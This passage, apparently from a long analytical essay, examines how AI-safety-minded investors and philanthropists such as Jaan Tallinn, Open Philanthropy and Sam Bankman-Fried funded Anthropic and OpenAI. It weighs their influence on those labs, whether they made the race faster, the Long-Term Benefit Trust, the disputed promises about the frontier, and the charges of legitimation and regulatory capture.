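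Instead he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who he thought would represent his concerns well. Muehlhauser had run MIRI and taken part in its 2013 discussion with Amodei and Karnofsky. By 2021 he worked at Open Philanthropy. He joined Anthropic's board and stepped down in May 2024.

With Muehlhauser as his representative, Tallinn could campaign freely while someone who shared his fears had a vote. But Muehlhauser owed the company the loyalty that Tallinn had wanted to avoid owing. He was also close to the people he was supposed to oversee, because Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy for years, was married to Anthropic's president. Nobody has published an example of a decision that Muehlhauser changed, and directors can rarely disclose such decisions.

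Investors often get a board seat after a large round, and at Anthropic that seat later went to a venture capitalist. The Currency's *The investors with a new way to win in Silicon Valley* describes Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, who led Anthropic's third round in May 2023, as the only outside investor on its board.

### Bankman-Fried's money

Anthropic's second round, in 2022, was much larger, raising $580 million to build infrastructure for experiments on large models. The company had around 40 employees at the time. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. He was then one of the largest donors to causes connected with effective altruism, including AI safety. His senior colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, as did Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

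Tallinn has pointed out that FTX's investment of about $500 million bought stock without voting rights. So about 86% of the money in the round came with no say in electing directors. Bankman-Fried could still ask for things before he paid and talk to the founders afterwards, but he could not vote against them. This was close to ideal for the founders, who got the computing power without giving up control.

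FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The administrators of the bankrupt company sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 to repay customers. The largest buyer was an investment company owned by Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. A safety-minded investor therefore displaces other money only while holding the shares, and may not get to choose who owns them next. In this case it helped that the shares carried no votes, because the new owners could not use them to steer the company either.

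Some investors in the first round may have had no votes either. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, was invited to invest and declined. As he remembers it, his money would have gone into a special-purpose vehicle, a company that pools several people's investments and appears as a single shareholder. The vehicle's manager would have cast the votes, and Dai did not know the manager as someone very concerned about AI risk. Anthropic told him this was common among start-ups. He agreed, but noted that some vehicles let each investor decide how to vote their part.

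### How much of the money was extra?

Forbes estimates that Tallinn put about $60 million into Anthropic over the two rounds, according to CzechCrunch. His investment added anywhere from nothing to that full amount to the company's funding, depending on how much of it others would have supplied without him. If others would certainly have supplied it all, he changed only who owned the shares.

If an investor puts in an amount I, and q is the chance that others would have supplied the same amount, the expected extra capital is (1 − q)I. For Tallinn's investment in Anthropic, that is $6 million if q = 0.9 and $30 million if q = 0.5.

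This formula leaves out a lead investor's influence on other investors, who see from his commitment that somebody has examined the company. If the whole first round depended on Tallinn's commitment, the relevant amount is $124 million, far more than he invested himself. The formula also assumes that displaced investors put their money somewhere harmless, but a venture capitalist who misses out on one AI lab may well buy shares in another. The last column of the table assumes that a fifth of the displaced money goes to other AI labs.

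| q | Extra capital for Anthropic from Tallinn's $60 million | Extra capital if the whole $124 million round depended on him | Extra capital for all AI labs from his $60 million, if 20% of displaced money goes to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $6 million | $12.4 million | $16.8 million |
| 0.7 | $18 million | $37.2 million | $26.4 million |
| 0.5 | $30 million | $62 million | $36 million |

If q was high, Tallinn hardly sped Anthropic up, but the company also hardly needed him, so he could do direct good only through whatever influence came with his shares. If q was low, he could have bargained for a great deal because the founders had few alternatives, but he was also helping to create a lab that might not otherwise have existed. He therefore cannot claim both that his money made no difference to the race and that Anthropic needed it enough to have to listen to him.

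Tallinn thinks q was close to 1. He has written that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. In most alternative histories, he argues, venture capitalists would have backed Anthropic from the start, as they did other companies founded by people from OpenAI. Adept, one such company, raised $65 million in April 2022, before the ChatGPT boom.

20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026) suggests the opposite, since the episode's title says that 21 of 22 venture capitalists turned Anthropic down. The title does not specify the round, and a company needs only one investor to agree. If each of 22 investors independently had a 1 in 22 chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − (21/22)²², or about 64%. The real chance of replacing Tallinn would have been lower if investors copied one another's doubts, or if the one who agreed could not cover the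 whole sum.

The timing also suggests a lower q. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critique of the company, quotes the journalist Karen Hao's conclusion that even Silicon Valley investors did not put unlimited sums into larger models until after ChatGPT. Anthropic's first two rounds came before ChatGPT. But Hao was writing about enormous sums, and a team that had just built GPT-3 could plausibly have raised $124 million without Tallinn.

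Bankman-Fried would have been harder to replace. Few investors in early 2022 would have paid $500 million for non-voting shares in a 40-person company. If q = 0.5, FTX added $250 million, more than four times what Tallinn is thought to have invested in total. If safety-minded money sped up the race, most of the effect probably came from the second round.

The value of q also depends on who refuses. If Tallinn alone had declined, Moskovitz or McClave could have paid more. If everyone in the AI safety community had declined, the founders would have had to go to investors who had turned them down or whom they did not want. An individual investor can therefore be replaceable even when the group is not. Tallinn has conceded that this is a fair criticism if his choice is judged as a policy for people like him. But he has tried to imagine a world in which he said no, and he does not find it obviously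 better.

### Does another lab make the race faster?

How much a dollar speeds up AI may depend on who spends it. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that the company's founders had already shown what they would do with money and chips. At OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand of Nvidia's most powerful chips at once, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Colleagues suggested growing more gradually, but he insisted. Most of Anthropic's seven founders also co-wrote the 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which showed competitors that spending more would work, because a model's performance improves predictably with more data, computing power and parameters.

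Amodei hurried because he thought a careful group with a lead could take time to make its models safe before releasing them, while a careless competitor would not. Hassabis's plan for DeepMind had relied on a similar lead, and each new competitor shortened it.

The critique states that it is not a balanced analysis. It sometimes treats the founders' work at OpenAI as if Anthropic's investors had paid for it. Those investors could affect only what happened after 2021, but they had less reason to be surprised by it because they knew they were backing the people who had scaled up GPT-3.

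Another argument, made in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, is that a strong competitor reduces investment in AI. If a single company clearly had the best product, it could charge high prices and would attract everyone's money. If several companies have comparable products, investors don't know which will win, and future competition will reduce the profits of all of them. Investors should therefore divide their money between the labs and perhaps invest less overall.

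The reasoning is sound for a market of fixed size, but investors' enthusiasm for AI grew much faster than competition could reduce it. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) reported that by September 2025 Anthropic was worth $183 billion, three times as much as six months earlier. The following May, OpenAI was worth more than four times as much. Anthropic may have taken customers and staff from OpenAI, but it doesn't seem to have left OpenAI short of money.

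### Can an investor change a company by staying in it?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named the two usual responses to an organisation's failings. People can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Economists who study socially responsible investment have since asked which works better for shareholders.

*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares selling a company's shares with keeping them and voting. When responsible investors sell a polluting company's shares, the price dips and investors who don't care about pollution buy at the lower price. With enough such buyers, the price soon recovers and the company can raise money almost as cheaply as before. Investors who keep their shares can vote for cleaner production. A shareholder who owns a ten-thousandth of the company pays only a ten-thousandth of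 the cost, so even mild concern for other people is enough to make her vote for it. In the paper's model, if most shareholders care a little, voting leads to the best outcome for society, whereas selling generally does not.

Refusing to invest in Anthropic would have been a form of exit. If q was high, investing did little harm and refusing would have done about as little good, which is the strongest argument for Tallinn's choice. But the case for voice depends on having a majority, and Anthropic's safety-minded investors were far from having one. Äripäev puts the company's valuation in the first round at $623 million, so the investors in that round together bought only about a fifth of it. Some of them may not have controlled their votes.

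A minority investor can still pay for changes. *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (2025), by Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp, shows that responsible investors can make a company cleaner even when ordinary investors would fund it anyway, as long as the responsible investors accept a lower return. Suppose a lab is worth $600 million and a venture capitalist offers $60 million for 10% of it. A safety-minded investor offers the same money for 8%, if the lab agrees to test every model for six months before release. The founders and staff would keep 92% of the company instead of 90%, so they would gain if the rule lowers the company's value by less than about 2.2%, or $13 million. For a stricter rule, the investor would have to accept a smaller stake for the same money.

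Tallinn does not seem to have made an offer like this. By his own account, the founders might have got a better price from venture capitalists. He did give up the right to press for profit, and if the founders valued that, he could have asked for something in return. His only known request was for Muehlhauser.

Daniel Green and Benjamin Roth warn in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital* (2025) against backing socially beneficial companies that commercial investors would have funded anyway. The commercial investors put their money elsewhere, so the responsible investor changes very little. An ordinary impact investor would see displacing commercial investors as a failure, but Tallinn wanted to displace them. His plan makes sense only if it matters who owns a company's shares, and ownership matters most when the owner has votes or the founders care what he thinks.

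Tallinn also had no good way to leave. A company listens to a customer who threatens to go elsewhere because it would lose future sales, but Anthropic already had Tallinn's money. If he had sold his shares, the buyer would probably have been less worried than he was. He could refuse to invest in later rounds, but by then the company had much richer backers.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Shareholders in such a company normally choose the directors, so they can replace any who strike a balance they dislike. Anthropic's main protection against its shareholders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people who elect some of the directors but have no financial interest in the company's success.

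According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company changed its charter at the end of its third funding round, led by Spark Capital, to create Class T stock. Only the Trust can hold this stock, which carries the right to elect and remove directors. Under the plan described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would first choose one of the company's five directors, then two, and eventually a majority of three. The increases depended on time and on how much money Anthropic raised.

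Unlike DeepMind's ethics board, the Trust had real power from the start because it could elect a director. Its influence was also designed to increase, and its trustees do not lose votes when the company sells new shares, whereas Tallinn's influence shrank with each funding round.

Nothing published shows that Tallinn or Moskovitz demanded the Trust. The founders had watched OpenAI struggle with the same problem and had their own reasons to want protection from investors. The early investors may have helped by not objecting. A venture capitalist who had bought a large stake in 2021, with a duty to maximise returns, might have fought harder against giving away control of the board. If so, this was the most valuable effect of safety-minded investors taking the place of venture capitalists. But Spark Capital invested on the same terms two years later, which suggests that venture capitalists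 would accept the Trust.

The Trust has some connections to the safety community. Christiano was a trustee before he worked for the US government and joined OpenAI's board. According to Anthropic, the trustees advise the board and its leaders on how to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. Their chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has stressed that the Trust also needs trustees who understand geopolitics. The directors they have chosen include Jay Kreps, the head of a data software company, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, neither of whom was known for work on catastrophic risks from AI.

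The Trust's power in a crisis is uncertain. Under Anthropic's design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Critics have also pointed out that the investors' rights agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot rule out limits on what directors chosen by the Trust may do, including dismissing the chief executive. Even with that power, OpenAI's board could not make its dismissal of the chief executive last in 2023. Anthropic's staff could also leave, and its suppliers of computing power are also investors.

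### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

Several people say they understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not build AI systems more capable than the best existing ones. This would have mattered a lot to an investor worried about a race, because it meant Anthropic could study powerful models without giving other labs a reason to hurry.

Moskovitz had the impression that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier when it launched a model. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI who was not an investor, reported that he came away from a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 thinking that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to go first. A critic of the company says that Nishad Singh, who invested with Bankman-Fried, had the same impression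 as Moskovitz, though this is second-hand.

The three accounts differ over what Anthropic was supposed to avoid. In Branwen's version, Anthropic could train the best model in the world as long as it kept the model private. None of the accounts gives Amodei's exact words, and none comes from Tallinn. Branwen's conversation took place after the first two funding rounds had closed, so it cannot have persuaded anyone to invest in them.

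Anthropic's public statements were looser. In March 2023 it said that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave safety researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It said it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. It released Claude to the public only after the gap between it and other companies' models had narrowed. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to develop more capable models only as fast as its safety measures allowed, but it did not promise to stay behind other companies.

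Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he never got the impression that the company would avoid advancing the state of the art. Before he joined, he understood its strategy was to think carefully about when to release models and to improve them for the sake of safety research. Other employees have told a critic that the company generally tried to stay behind the frontier for a while but never explicitly committed to doing so.

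In a fundraising document that TechCrunch obtained in spring 2023, however, Anthropic told some potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for others to catch up. A company that intended to remain second-best would seem to have little reason to raise money with this argument.

The debate intensified in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed its peers on most common tests. Defenders replied that it was only slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-4, and worse than one version of GPT-4 on some tests. Later Claude models have routinely advanced the frontier, so if Anthropic had a policy against doing so in 2022, it no longer follows that policy.

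Amodei may have described a plan that his listeners took for a promise, or he may have made a promise and changed his mind when ChatGPT started a commercial race. Some critics suspect he was deliberately vague. The evidence does not show which explanation is right. Anthropic could have prevented much of the suspicion by announcing that its strategy had changed.

Moskovitz could do little about it. Investors often negotiate contracts that require their consent for actions such as selling the company or issuing a new class of shares. An investor could also ask for a clause about releasing AI models before investing, though that would be unusual. No such clause at Anthropic has become public. If the assurance was only spoken, it depended on the founders continuing to think it was a good idea.

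### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it. Tallinn later told the host of Manifold that the institute had argued internally about whether to include a deadline. It chose six months partly to make it obvious that no pause would happen without governments.

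Anthropic did not sign. Co-founder Jack Clark told Semafor that the company had a policy of not signing petitions, and the company called the debate helpful. The policy is reasonable for a business, but it also let Anthropic avoid saying whether it agreed.

The letter was a good test of what Tallinn's investments had achieved. It asked every lab to stop together, so signing would not have obliged Anthropic to fall behind on its own. He had spent over ten years getting to know the people who ran these companies, and many of them privately shared his concerns. Yet none of the labs he had funded signed the letter. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the labs talked sensibly about the need to coordinate and be careful, but that "when" was always missing from the discussion.

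Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed", but he did not blame Anthropic in particular and still considered it the most safety-conscious of the labs. He praised it for holding Claude back and for "Constitutional AI", a method that trains a model to follow written principles. But he was not sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such systems. He now wanted governments to limit how much computing power a company could use to train a model, which would apply to careless labs as well as careful ones.

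The letter alone is too harsh a test of whether Tallinn's investment displaced careless money. A different owner of the same shares is unlikely to have persuaded Anthropic to sign, and might have pressed it to release Claude sooner. The benefit of avoiding such pressure is almost impossible to observe, and it shrank as Google and other large companies invested and Tallinn's share of the company fell.

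### A smaller voice

Tallinn told Äripäev in 2025 that several rounds had considerably diluted his stake. Forbes later estimated it at 1.15%, according to CzechCrunch. If he had spent all $60 million at the first round's valuation of $623 million, he would have started with 9.6%. He spent some of it at a later price, so his peak was probably lower, but he has still lost most of his percentage. At one vote per share, 1.15% would give him about one vote in 87.

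In April 2026 Anthropic was holding back the general release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time, because of what it could do. Hsu, the host of Manifold, asked Tallinn whether he had helped bring this about. "Not directly," Tallinn replied. He said that Anthropic's board had grown with the company, so each stakeholder had less of a voice. He added that decisions were now made so quickly that they were hard to follow from Estonia, where he lives. Hsu had suggested, based on an AI's estimate, that Tallinn had a permanent observer seat on the board. Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected this.

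By then his stated aim was more modest than steering companies. He told Äripäev, as quoted by CzechCrunch, that he tried to invest in AI companies simply so he could be there and talk to people. He told an interviewer on Manifold that he did not think he could make them act against their wishes.

Tallinn nevertheless called the Mythos decision the first serious counterexample to his belief that AI companies would not restrain themselves, and hoped it would relieve the pressure on other labs to release everything as quickly as possible. He also described Anthropic as more consensus-based than its rivals, because its seven founders had been fairly equal from the start. An outsider who wants to change a decision there has to persuade several people who have worked together for years and no longer need his money.

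## When does a safety funder's involvement legitimise a lab?

A respected person's involvement legitimises a lab when it makes the lab's work seem acceptable or safe. This can happen against that person's wishes and without any change in how the lab behaves. When Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021, he worried that people might take his money as approval. Anthropic may still benefit from his reputation, even though it no longer needs his money.

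### How a good name passes to a lab

The process usually goes like this:

1. Someone whom the AI safety community trusts joins a lab's board, gives it a grant or buys its shares.
2. People who cannot see inside the lab conclude that it must be fairly careful, since he would surely not have backed it otherwise.
3. They treat the lab better. A researcher accepts a job there, a donor stops worrying about it, and an official gives more weight to its advice on regulation.
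4. The lab ends up with better staff, fewer critics and more political influence, whether or not it has become any safer.

A safety funder's backing justifies more trust in a lab only if the funder tends to choose careful labs or makes labs careful after choosing them. Suppose an observer gives a lab a 30% chance of being careful, and believes the funder would back a careful lab 60% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. If the funder backs this lab, her estimate should rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%. But if the funder picks labs because they are likely to become powerful, and would back either kind half the time, her estimate should stay at 30%.

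Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI largely because it expected the lab to be important, but a careless lab could also be important. However, Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the page that announced the grant, said the lab's leaders appeared to be "highly value-aligned with us", so a reader could reasonably have taken it as an endorsement. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication.

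Several endorsements can also look like more evidence than they are. If a second funder with the same habits examines the lab independently and backs it, the observer's estimate should rise from 56% to 79%, but it should stay at 56% if the second funder backs the lab only because the first did. This difference matters in a community as small and close-knit as AI safety.

A lab can also make its funder more respectable. Work on AI risk needed more legitimacy in 2017, and Open Philanthropy hoped that its partnership with OpenAI would help. One commenter on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a blog post from that spring, reported that most machine-learning researchers thought people who worried about superintelligence were uneducated cranks who had read too much science fiction. Another, who had worked at a machine-learning start-up, disagreed, saying that his colleagues had taken the problem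 seriously enough to debate it over lunch, though they thought it was a long way off.

### Hoffman's argument about the board seat

Benjamin Ross Hoffman, the safety-community blogger who wrote the post (not the investor Reid Hoffman), made the best-known argument about legitimation in a companion piece, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017). OpenAI's founding donors had pledged $1 billion, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million was only 3% of what the lab expected to have, and some people thought Karnofsky's board seat was a bargain. Hoffman drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that if the money was too little to matter to OpenAI, the lab must have received something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support for it as a safety venture. He called the deal "mutual validation".

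The argument depends on Open Philanthropy's money being minor for OpenAI, but one commenter rightly objected that OpenAI did not yet have the pledged $1 billion. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that year's total.

Hoffman argued that if the money was large for OpenAI, then Open Philanthropy had substantially expanded an organisation that he thought was making AI more dangerous. He considered the grant a mistake either way. But this second objection is about speeding up AI, not endorsement, and it persuades only people who already think OpenAI was harmful. A grant can also help a lab through both the money and the funder's name.

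He also assumed that OpenAI would not have given away a board seat. A commenter called Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with someone closely connected to both organisations, suggested that it might have. On this account, OpenAI may have wanted Karnofsky's advice and attached a price only so that it could refuse seats to everyone else. Moskovitz's recollection in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* that Altman would not have minded a refusal is consistent with this.

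Hoffman wrote that if OpenAI had only wanted advice, it could have asked Karnofsky to come over and talk. He thought even a nominal donation suggested that the lab valued Open Philanthropy's visible support. This inference is hasty, because a director, unlike an occasional visitor, sees confidential papers and has a reason to spend time on them. Open Philanthropy had also proposed the partnership, after OpenAI asked only about money for safety research. The form of the deal is therefore better evidence of what Open Philanthropy wanted than of what OpenAI wanted.

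Aceso Under Glass pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it may not have needed anyone's endorsement. Another commenter could not think of anyone who had concluded that OpenAI was serious about safety because Open Philanthropy was working with it. Hoffman replied that he was less worried about people who already knew the subject than about newcomers a year later, who would see that the community's main funder supported both OpenAI and the other safety groups. He expected newcomers to assume that everyone approved of OpenAI if those groups did not criticise it openly.

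In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman wrote that he had discussed OpenAI with many people in the AI risk community. They often tried to make a good case for it, but none would say that founding it as conceived had been a good idea. His acquaintances were not a random sample, but if they were at all typical, the grant to OpenAI made the community look more favourable to the lab than it was.

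Hoffman's suggestion that the grant was partly a snub to other safety organisations is weaker. By his count, it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and he recalled internet commenters calling it a slap in the face for MIRI, which had received a sixtieth as much. But MIRI's grant was small because Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about its research. An intent to snub MIRI is also unlikely because, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), the funder later that year recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, an eighth of OpenAI's grant.

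Open Philanthropy defended the partnership on the grounds that it gave access to people who would shape the field. It expected to form relationships with top researchers, learn which ways of reducing risk were likely to work, and be better placed to promote its ideas. OpenAI's researchers did turn out to be important, but Karnofsky already knew some of the most important ones because he shared a house with them, so not all of his access came from the grant. The defence also leaves Hoffman's question about what Open Philanthropy gave up for the partnership unanswered, because it only explains why Open Philanthropy might think that giving up a lot was worthwhile.

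Later critics went further than Hoffman. They claimed that Altman saw the effective altruism movement as a group that might denounce labs for trying to build AGI, and that Open Philanthropy's support turned it into a source of recruits who kept their doubts private. In their account, he no longer needed them once OpenAI was rich and famous. This is a guess about Altman's motives, and he was not yet OpenAI's chief executive when it received the grant. Open Philanthropy was not simply used, since it was also trying to win OpenAI over.

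### Recruitment

A good reputation on safety probably helps a lab most with hiring, because some of the best researchers care about the dangers of AI and would rather work somewhere that takes them seriously.

80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy has long funded, advertised jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic in the AI safety category of its job board. A critic wrote to its staff to object. Some of the jobs had little to do with safety, such as supporting the office's Mac computers or building and managing web products, but the board described its listings as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. The critic guessed that over half of readers knew little about how the labs had intensified competition. The charity removed one job, on a team handling human data, because the role looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement.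 Nine months later the critic complained publicly that little else had changed.

The label is hardest to defend for ordinary jobs. Someone who fixes laptops at a lab does little to speed up AI or make it safer, and the lab could easily hire somebody else. A gifted engineer could do more harm or more good, because she may speed up the lab's work and may also influence her colleagues. Hoffman also worried that people who heard about AI safety and wanted to help would find OpenAI first, and that groups working on long-term alignment would struggle to attract them. He likewise complained that Karnofsky would now spend much of his AI safety time on OpenAI.

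Tallinn has pointed out that leaders who acknowledge the risk of extinction are also more legitimate in the eyes of their own staff. On Manifold, he gave Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, as an example of someone who dismisses the risk. Mark Zuckerberg ended up paying billions for talent, which Tallinn took as at least some evidence that dismissing the risk costs money. This is weak evidence, because Meta was also trying to catch up with its competitors and would have had to pay well anyway.

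A leader's warning about extinction does not by itself show why he gives it, because a sincere warning can also be useful to him. Comparing what he tells recruits with what he tells people who want something else helps. In 2023, Anthropic warned the public about the dangers of a race while telling potential investors that the leading companies would soon be too far ahead to catch. Both statements may have been honest, but a recruit who heard only the warning would have had an incomplete picture.

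### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a company or industry gets the government to regulate in its favour. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. He was replying to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

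The suspicion that large AI companies support safety laws to hold back smaller rivals has a sound economic basis. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $5 billion, but 25% for a start-up with $20 million. The big company might therefore welcome the law even if it thought the danger was imaginary. A reputation for safety makes its support more persuasive, and respected safety funders add to that reputation.

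Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director, also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He is one of the Democratic Party's best-known donors, so his reputation was unlikely to have much influence on a Republican White House. A week after the accusation, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic wanted to speak honestly about risks and benefits, and that he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance's recent comments on AI. The company also argued for a single national standard, which would reduce the patchwork of state laws that Sacks disliked.

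California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the law that best tests the charge. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei liked this distinction. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he said Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it. He had mixed feelings about the previous year's bill because its precise tests might quickly go out of date.

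SB 53 therefore does little to the small start-ups that Sacks said he was defending. An analysis by the California State Assembly listed AI safety groups, labour organisations and Anthropic among the bill's supporters. Several technology trade associations opposed it or wanted amendments, though a law that protected big companies should have appealed to their larger members. However, a lab that already publishes safety plans loses little by supporting a law that makes its rivals do the same. Amendments had also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures. These changes made the bill easier for every large developer to accept, including Anthropic.

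A safety donor can sincerely want rules that also make money for a lab, so the donor's sincerity does not settle whether their involvement legitimises the lab. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described similar coalitions of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could then sell more illegal drink. The rules a donor wants may still be good, but somebody has to judge them by their effects rather than by the character of the people who proposed them.

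Sacks left his White House post in March 2026 but still chaired the president's council of science advisers. That September Amodei called on the labs to "pace the frontier", meaning to develop their most capable systems more slowly, and Altman agreed. Sacks told them to go ahead, but Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that he objected to the antitrust exemption and government approval system they wanted in return. Townhall, a conservative outlet, reprinted his post in a sympathetic article, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). In the post, he told the labs to stop pretending that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was independent, because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

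With this remark, Sacks extended his accusation from one company to the network of people around it. Shared friends and funders are a good reason to check an evaluator's findings, but they do not show that any finding is wrong. If METR reported bad news about other labs but was lenient with Anthropic, that would be stronger evidence of bias.

On his reasoning, neither response to his challenge to slow down could show that the labs meant what they said. Slowing down is expensive, so it could be evidence of sincerity, but he also wrote that it would be "simply good business", because the labs could be liable for damage and customers prefer predictable products. He would therefore see labs that slowed down as only serving themselves, and labs that carried on as proving that they had wanted regulatory capture all along.

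Tallinn told Manifold that a company that slows down by itself drops out of the race, which continues without it. Sacks thought this did not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, because they were far enough ahead to set the pace together. He suggested that they "agree not to build" superintelligence, but refused them the antitrust exemption that would make it safe for competitors to sign such an agreement.

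Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was becoming a panic (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). According to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, he also said it made no sense for Amodei to run a frontier lab if he thought the technology would end humanity. Benjamin Ross Hoffman had found OpenAI puzzling for much the same reason nine years earlier, though Hoffman thought the danger was real and Sacks thinks people exaggerate it.

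Some of Anthropic's opponents now cite its early investors' philanthropy as part of their case against the company. In an opinion column, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) complains that Moskovitz helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed fellows at the Guardian and Fast Company. Readers are entitled to know who funds journalism about an industry. But Wilcox treats the funding as grounds for suspicion, and proving bias would require articles that treated Anthropic more favourably than the facts justified.

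### Who decides what counts as safety?

Scholars who study AI's present harms have a separate complaint about the same donors. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's work on AI ethics until 2020 and then founded her own research institute, argued in Wired in 2022 that effective altruism was pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety. In her view, a few very rich donors had directed money and talent toward a hypothetical superintelligence and also funded companies trying to build it. She thought this left less attention for people AI was already hurting, such as badly paid data workers.

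Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors explained in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) how such a community sustains itself. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research and prize competitions. A student might find the subject through a forum, get career advice, and enter a competition whose organisers have already decided which questions matter. Later she may work for a lab or advise a government, where her idea of safety looks like neutral expertise.

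The research grants that followed the Puerto Rico conference partly fit this description, since two donors paid for the whole first round. But some of the winning projects, such as those on autonomous weapons, matter to people who never think about superintelligence. A small group of donors may also dominate a subject because nobody else will pay for it, as was true of AI risk in 2009, and the source of the money does not determine whether the ideas are right.

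The criticism is more damaging when applied to legitimation. A funder who is worried about extinction may examine a lab's alignment research closely and never ask how it got its training data. Wilcox points out that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims over pirated books it used to train Claude. Tallinn could have had good reasons to think Anthropic was the most careful lab about catastrophic risks and still have known nothing about the books. An author who heard that a well-known safety philanthropist had backed the company would probably not realise how narrow his approval was.

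### The case for staying involved

Funders can avoid legitimising a lab by having nothing to do with it. But then they know only what the lab publishes, its leaders have less reason to respond to them, and the lab will probably carry on without them.

People who disagreed with the critic of 80,000 Hours made a similar case for working inside a lab, even in a role with little power. They argued that an employee at least knows what is going on, can create a record of internal warnings or become a whistleblower, and is already in place if the lab's politics change. They also argued that researchers who make AI more capable might take the danger more seriously if they had lunch every day with a colleague who worried about it. The critic accepted that whistleblowing could justify staying, but doubted that many people would do it if they were not already speaking up.

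A funder who stays involved with a lab so that he can speak up when it matters is useful only if he eventually does, and there is always a reason to wait. Friendship with people at the lab may make speaking up harder. Tallinn said on Manifold that he does not find it difficult to be friendly with people at the labs while worrying about their work, because his conscious mind does all the worrying and his intuition is "kind of clueless" about AI risk. This probably helps him keep their trust, but a person who never feels alarmed in their company may be slower to object.

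Critics also don't always lose their audience by leaving. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the AI race could threaten humanity by the end of the decade. Some of his former colleagues supported him publicly, and the debate was still growing when Amodei called for a slowdown. According to Wilcox, a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. Most employees could not get that kind of attention, and those who could would get it only once. A funder who leaves quietly is in an even worse position, because nobody learns why he left.

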